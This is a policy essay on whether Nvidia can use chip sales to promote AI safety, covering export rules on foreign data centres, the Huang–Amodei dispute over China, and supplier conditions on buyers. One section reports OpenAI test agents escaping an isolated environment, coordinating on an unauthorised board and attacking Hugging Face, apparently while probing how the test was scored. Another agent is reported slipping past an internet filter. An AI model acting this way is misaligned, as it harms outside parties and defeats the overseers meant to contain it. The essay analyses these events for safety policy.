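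Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5* (2026) describes guidance from May that applied the same headquarters test to sales, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore already counted as Chinese.

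Twelve million TPP is equivalent to only 758 H100s or 334 B200s, according to National Law Review. On the assumptions used above, 334 B200s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the SB 53 threshold of 10²⁶, which they would take about 12 years to reach. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which matched the H100 in processing speed and came to about 32 million TPP, so the rule would cover a similar cluster. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between sites, because it adds up data centres that share work over a network.

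According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the seller must get information from the data centre operator about its know-your-customer checks, including whether people in the listed countries own or control any of its tenants. If the operator won't answer, the seller is presumed to know about a prohibited use unless it can settle the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" here also includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable.

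Duties continue after delivery. The seller must warn the recipient that a later change of use may need a licence. Chips already installed can come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to the listed companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies get no exception for data centres they run abroad. Operators already providing this much computing power to the listed companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

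One part of the rule, in its preamble, is directly about training. It extends the licence requirement to cases where a tenant from an unlisted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company. Suppose a neocloud in Norway has 10,000 B200s and rents 400 of them to a Singaporean start-up that is training a model for a firm in Shanghai. The 400 chips come to 14.4 million TPP, so if Nvidia knew about the arrangement, it would need a licence to sell the neocloud more chips. If the neocloud rented the other 9,600 to an American laboratory that hardly tested its models, the rule would not require anyone to ask about the testing.

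Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the licence requirement as depending "on the end customer". What the customer computes matters only in marginal cases, mainly through an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content. A Chinese bank running a customer-service chatbot could need a licence just as a military contractor would. The rule's text also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company might still rent chips in Texas.

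The earlier AI Diffusion rule controlled the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also listed renting out compute to help train such a model for certain foreign companies as a warning sign. The Trump administration's May 2025 policy treated training on rented chips for Chinese companies as a sign of possible weapons or military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The November rule has since removed the control on weights.

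Nvidia says it is implementing the rule "worldwide" and will work with the industry to comply, but its announcement does not include how it will check tenants. It has also stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Its 49% limit on Chinese clients fits an older control, which the Commerce Department now reads as covering data centres where a listed company uses more than half the computing power. The limit is far too high for the new threshold of 12 million TPP, which a data centre with more than 680 B200s would exceed if it gave 49% of its capacity to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported the limit on the day the rule came out, so Nvidia may have set it before it knew the details. Nvidia should tell its neoclouds that 49% is no longer safe.

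The rule may not survive in its current form. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. It adds that the department had supported a bill to give it the power it now claims. Nvidia says it supports legislation to authorise the rule, and Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act contains similar provisions.

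Whatever happens in court, the rule weakens the argument that a chipmaker cannot be expected to know who uses its products. The government now expects Nvidia to find out who rents from a foreign data centre, who owns those tenants and, in some cases, for whom they are training models. Once Nvidia has this information, asking whether a very large tenant has a safety framework would take little extra work. But Nvidia would have to build the same process for American data centres, where most of the leading laboratories' training presumably takes place.

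### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A supplier's safety commitment should be judged partly on whether it would have helped in a real incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated, and between 11 and 13 July agents from the test broke into Hugging Face. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

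Under a commitment to check buyers and locations, Nvidia would have found nothing wrong, since OpenAI may lawfully buy any accelerator Nvidia sells and the chips were presumably where they belonged. OpenAI also uses other firms' processors, so some or all of the agents may have run on those instead.

OpenAI would also have qualified under a rule that Nvidia supply very large orders only to buyers with a published safety framework, because it has had one since 2023. The rule might have helped a little more if it had required the laboratory to follow its framework and report failures. Even then, Nvidia would not have known from a general promise to test dangerous capabilities safely that this particular test environment leaked. OpenAI itself did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

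If large orders had been reported to the government, officials would have learned that OpenAI had a great many chips, which they already knew. Order size is a particularly poor guide here because the agents were running in a test, which needed far fewer than the 16,000 chips of a large training run and perhaps only a few racks.

Conditions built into the chips would mostly have failed for the same reason. OpenAI would have had a valid licence, and a limit on the size of training clusters does not restrict a modest amount of inference. Requiring several parties to approve large training runs could have mattered earlier, but only if the approvers had foreseen the problem and refused. A remote switch could have stopped the agents if somebody had used it by 13 July, but nobody who might have held it knew what was happening. Once OpenAI knew, it could stop its own agents without Nvidia's help.

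OpenAI then announced on 18 August that it had, on its own initiative, paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This is good evidence that a laboratory can stop without pressure from a supplier, but weaker evidence that laboratories will stop in time. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and afterwards paused training and much other work on its most capable models.

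If OpenAI had refused to pause, Nvidia could have held back its next delivery. The chips already installed would have kept running, so the delay would have affected what OpenAI could train months later. Nvidia could also have raised the matter as a shareholder and, by September, as the buyer of the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. The purchase gives it a commercial reason to care how its customers run such tests. There is no public record of whether Nvidia raised the matter.

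Nvidia might do more good by designing safer systems than by deciding who can buy its chips. It sells network processors that can filter a server's traffic separately from the server's main software, so an agent that took over the server would not automatically control the filter. Nvidia could make strict isolation the default in the clusters it helps laboratories design, at least for testing agents that can hack. Customers could turn this protection off, and it might not have stopped the July attack, but Nvidia could offer it without judging customers' safety records or asking what they were training.

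## Whether refusing a buyer would reduce the danger or move the sale

Refusing an order is a seller's strongest penalty, but it works only if the buyer can't get similar chips from somebody else. Huang has argued for years that Chinese buyers can, and he gives this as a reason to let Nvidia sell to them. The same objection would apply if Nvidia refused an American laboratory for training models carelessly, a case the export debate has mostly ignored.

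### What Huang and Amodei disagree about

Huang made the argument in prepared remarks to House members on 1 December 2026, which The Business Times printed in full in *I take full responsibility*. He said that restrictions on American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market". Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, also designs Ascend accelerators, Nvidia's main competition in China. Huang said it would use its home sales to grow, develop standards that compete with American ones, and expand China's influence abroad. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. On this view, a refused buyer still trains its models, but on chips that Washington can't influence.

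Huang also worries about software. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if a DeepSeek model came out first on Huawei's chips (*dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript*, 2026). If developers wrote their models for Huawei's chips, those models might run worse on American chips.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks selling chips to China is a mistake. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes a January 2026 post in which Amodei wrote that America cannot get the Chinese "addicted" to its chips. He argued that China will build its own chip industry "one way or another", but that this will take many years, and American chips would give China a big boost in the meantime.

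Amodei and Huang both expect China to develop its own chips. They disagree about how well those chips can replace Nvidia's now, and about whether American sales would slow Huawei down. Both could be partly right, because refusing to sell might hold back Chinese laboratories this year but leave Huawei stronger in ten years. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be the most dangerous should therefore lean towards Amodei's position, even if Huang is right about the long run.

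### How close Huawei's chips are

The makers' specifications allow a rough comparison. The last column shows how fast each chip reads its memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a finished model is answering users.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 × 10¹⁵ | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 |
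| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 8.0 |

Huang's argument is strong for the H20. The 910C, a Chinese chip, does about five times as much arithmetic as the H20, so a laboratory that couldn't buy H20s for training might do better with the 910C. The argument is weaker for the H200 and much weaker for Blackwell. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA in November 2026, noted that Chinese chips had yet to match some of the H200's capabilities and that Nvidia's software made the H200 particularly useful for training.

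Chip specifications also overstate how easily a laboratory can switch suppliers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's. In December 2025, Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said training the leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). But the gap may be closing. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu said it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Huawei chips.

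A refused buyer also needs another supplier with chips to sell. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020 under American rules, and Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, new customers will at first lengthen queues and raise prices rather than increase supply. Over several years, the extra income could pay for new factories, as Huang fears. The Match Act would partly address this, because it would make American allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

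### The H20 and H200 licences

The United States has changed its rules several times on which chips Nvidia may sell to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, so Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips there if they gave the government 15% of the revenue (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). By then Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20. In December Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it could.

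Trump agreed that month to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The January 2026 rule capped the quantity and required checks on buyers and independent testing in the United States. The government also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

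The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August. By November, CNA reported, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, and gave no reason.

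Nvidia's decision probably changed little at first, because Beijing was already refusing most of the chips. That is evidence against Huang's hope of making China depend on American technology, since the Chinese government would rather leave its own companies short of chips than let them become dependent. The refusal also fits Amodei's view that China will build its own chips whatever America sells.

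The chips waiting in Hong Kong would add more computing power than Huawei supplied in China in the first half of 2026, so releasing them would matter a great deal to Chinese laboratories. Huawei said in 2025 that its next chips, the Ascend 950 series, would do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit numbers, around half the H200's speed. If its current chips average between half and four-fifths of an H200, the 572,000 it shipped in China in those six months equal 290,000 to 460,000 H200s.

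### Zero per cent or 34 per cent

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* (2025). The market research firm IDC gave a much higher estimate, putting Nvidia at 34% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and Huawei at 28%, according to Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). The 2025 column below is approximate because it is calculated backwards from the changes IDC reported.

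| Accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | Just over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| Other makers | Just under 400,000 | 758,000 |
| Total | 1.9 million | 2.0 million |

Huang and IDC were probably counting different things. Huang spoke before the H200 licences, and seems to have meant the advanced data-centre chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether it included smuggled Blackwell chips. Its figure may also include weaker products that need no licence. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of one such card, the RTX Pro 5500. Some of the demand for chips that Washington restricted has therefore gone to Nvidia's own cheaper products.

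The table supports Huang on the number of chips, but not necessarily on training capacity. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips, and its rivals shipped about 630,000 more. In that count, a small chip for running models is equal to an H200, and much of the growth was in chips other than GPUs, a category that includes chips designed for running trained models. Chinese companies could have replaced every missing Nvidia chip and still have less capacity for training.

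Nvidia's decline has at least three overlapping causes: American limits, Beijing's limits, and better Chinese chips. IDC's figures don't show how many of Huawei's extra 270,000 chips it would have sold without the American limits. Shipment figures also leave out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so a laboratory's total computing power could grow while imports fell.

### Signs of shortage

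Prices suggest that Chinese buyers can't easily replace an H200. One source told CNA that by late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. A worldwide shortage may explain part of the rise, but buyers with a good local alternative would be unlikely to pay so much.

People at Chinese laboratories also describe a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In January 2026, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. After Washington restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure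 mounts*. All three have a reason to complain because they want more chips, but Lau's remark is more credible because Tencent also has reasons to reassure its investors.

Huang disagrees. He said in May 2026 that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his estimate that China's AI market is worth $50 billion. But he seems to have been talking mainly about national security, and China's army could have enough chips while its internet companies do not.

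A chip shortage mostly slows training. With 10,000 H200s, about what several Chinese internet companies each received, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 11 months at 35% of peak speed. With 100,000, it would take about a month. A refusal can delay each large run by several months, unless the laboratory rents or smuggles the missing chips. The Indian Express mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, some refused buyers ended up with Nvidia's chips anyway.

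The evidence so far supports Amodei on the most advanced chips over the next few years and Huang on weak chips like the H20. It doesn't settle whether American sales would have slowed Huawei in the long run, because Beijing never let Chinese companies buy freely enough to test this.

### A refused laboratory in the United States

An American laboratory has better alternatives than a Chinese one because it can lawfully buy or rent accelerators from Nvidia's strongest competitors, mainly Google, Amazon and AMD. In practice it can't use Huawei's Ascend chips, because the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could break American export rules.

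Google and Anthropic already rely heavily on Google's TPU chips. In *Jensen Huang*, Patel suggested to Huang that the biggest buyers depend less on Nvidia's software because they write their own low-level code. Huang replied that Nvidia's system is more flexible and available in every cloud, and that a company that builds its own chips usually has to run them itself. Dependence on Nvidia's software matters most to a small laboratory, which may have built everything on it and have nobody to rewrite the code.

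Rewriting the software would probably take a capable team some months, and getting enough chips would take longer. AMD and OpenAI announced their six-gigawatt deal in October 2025 and planned the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026. Also in October 2025, Anthropic announced it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt arriving during 2026. So even a rich customer with a willing supplier should expect to wait about a year for a very large cluster. Huang told Patel that adding chip-making capacity takes two or three years.

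If Nvidia refused to sell a laboratory 50,000 chips, competitors such as AMD could not quickly supply them instead, because they rely on the same factories as Nvidia. Patel cited a forecast that AI chips would use 60% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027. He also said that Nvidia had nearly $100 billion of purchase commitments with manufacturers and suppliers of memory and packaging.

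A laboratory that Nvidia refused could still outbid other buyers for AMD's or Google's chips, some of which would be freed up as other companies bought the Nvidia chips it had wanted. After a while, roughly the same number of chips would be doing about the same amount of work, though the refused laboratory would have paid more and waited longer. The danger would fall only if the laboratories that gained chips were more careful than the one that lost them. That seems reasonable to expect if Nvidia refuses only laboratories with obviously bad practices.

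A shortage also means that Nvidia would lose little money by refusing a buyer. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules on foreign data centres could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who was then running the company, replied that the rules would not reduce revenue at all because demand for its newest chips far exceeded supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia can give up those sales without losing revenue, it can afford to turn away one careless American laboratory.

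Most laboratories would probably accept a mild safety condition rather than leave. Publishing a safety framework might occupy a few people for a few months, while moving to other chips could take a year and tens of millions of dollars. But a laboratory might well switch to avoid a condition that delayed a major release by six months. Nvidia acting alone could therefore ask for published frameworks, incident reports and notice of large training runs, but not much more. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* suggests that American AI companies may already fear that Nvidia will give them fewer chips if they speak up for export controls. Huang denied on Patel's podcast that Nvidia would do this. If the fear is real, Nvidia has more influence than its public statements imply.

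### If every supplier set the same condition

If Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon jointly required their largest customers to publish and follow a safety framework, a laboratory that refused would have almost nowhere to train a frontier model. None of the four would lose a customer to another by imposing this condition. It would also cover Google's and Amazon's own models if the two companies applied it to themselves.

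Huang said in his Senate statement that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together. A careless laboratory that can choose among several suppliers is a similar problem, though he has not suggested treating it the same way.

An agreement among suppliers to refuse a buyer would be risky under competition law. The suppliers could reduce the risk by each adopting a standard from an outside source, such as a government or an independent body, and deciding separately how to apply it. A legal requirement would be safer still. Even so, a smaller chipmaker might suspect that Nvidia's lawyers had drafted a standard only Nvidia could afford to meet.

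The suppliers also have different interests. Google competes with some of its customers, while Amazon and Nvidia have invested in some of theirs. AMD, with its much smaller market share, has the most to gain from a customer that Nvidia turns away. Neither AMD nor Amazon signed the White House accord, so adding chip sales to it would bind Nvidia and Google, but a laboratory they refused could still approach two large suppliers.

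Cheating would be hard to spot in small deals because sales contracts are private, but easier in the deals that matter most, since companies usually announce gigawatt-sized orders and nobody can hide a data centre that large for long. The pressure to cheat would grow if chips became plentiful, because a supplier with unsold stock would lose money on every refusal.

The companies might also agree on a very weak standard, perhaps one as loose as Nvidia's own framework. If everyone followed it, it could still help by catching laboratories with no safety framework at all, but critics could fairly complain that the suppliers had used it to avoid a stricter law.

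### "If we don't sell it, somebody else will"

Whether refusing a sale would change anything is a separate question from whether the seller is responsible. People often assume that if refusing would change nothing, the seller isn't responsible.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example of the difference. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, the laboratory will hire someone keener, who will work faster. George should therefore take the job if only results matter. Williams thought this answer was too quick, because it overlooks the idea that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do.

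Anyone who judges actions only by their results will reject Williams's point. But they should still want good evidence that the sale would move to another seller, and for the best chips that evidence is mixed. Even a one-in-five chance that refusing a dangerous buyer would delay it by a year could justify losing a sale that Nvidia can replace from its waiting list.

Huang doesn't think a sale is always justified just because the buyer could turn to a competitor. He told House members that his argument did not mean "every sale should be permitted" and that national security must set the boundaries. So he accepts that it can be right to refuse a buyer even when Huawei would sell to it. He would leave that judgement to the government, but his argument for doing so is about who should decide and doesn't depend on competition from Huawei.

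The substitution argument counts against refusing sales, but not against asking a large buyer about its safety tests, reporting very large orders to the government or designing clusters that isolate dangerous experiments, because few customers would change suppliers over any of these. Even if refusals were proven to work, that alone would not oblige Nvidia to refuse anyone. Nvidia would still need fair grounds for choosing whom to turn away, and a laboratory that had broken no law could reasonably ask what those grounds were.
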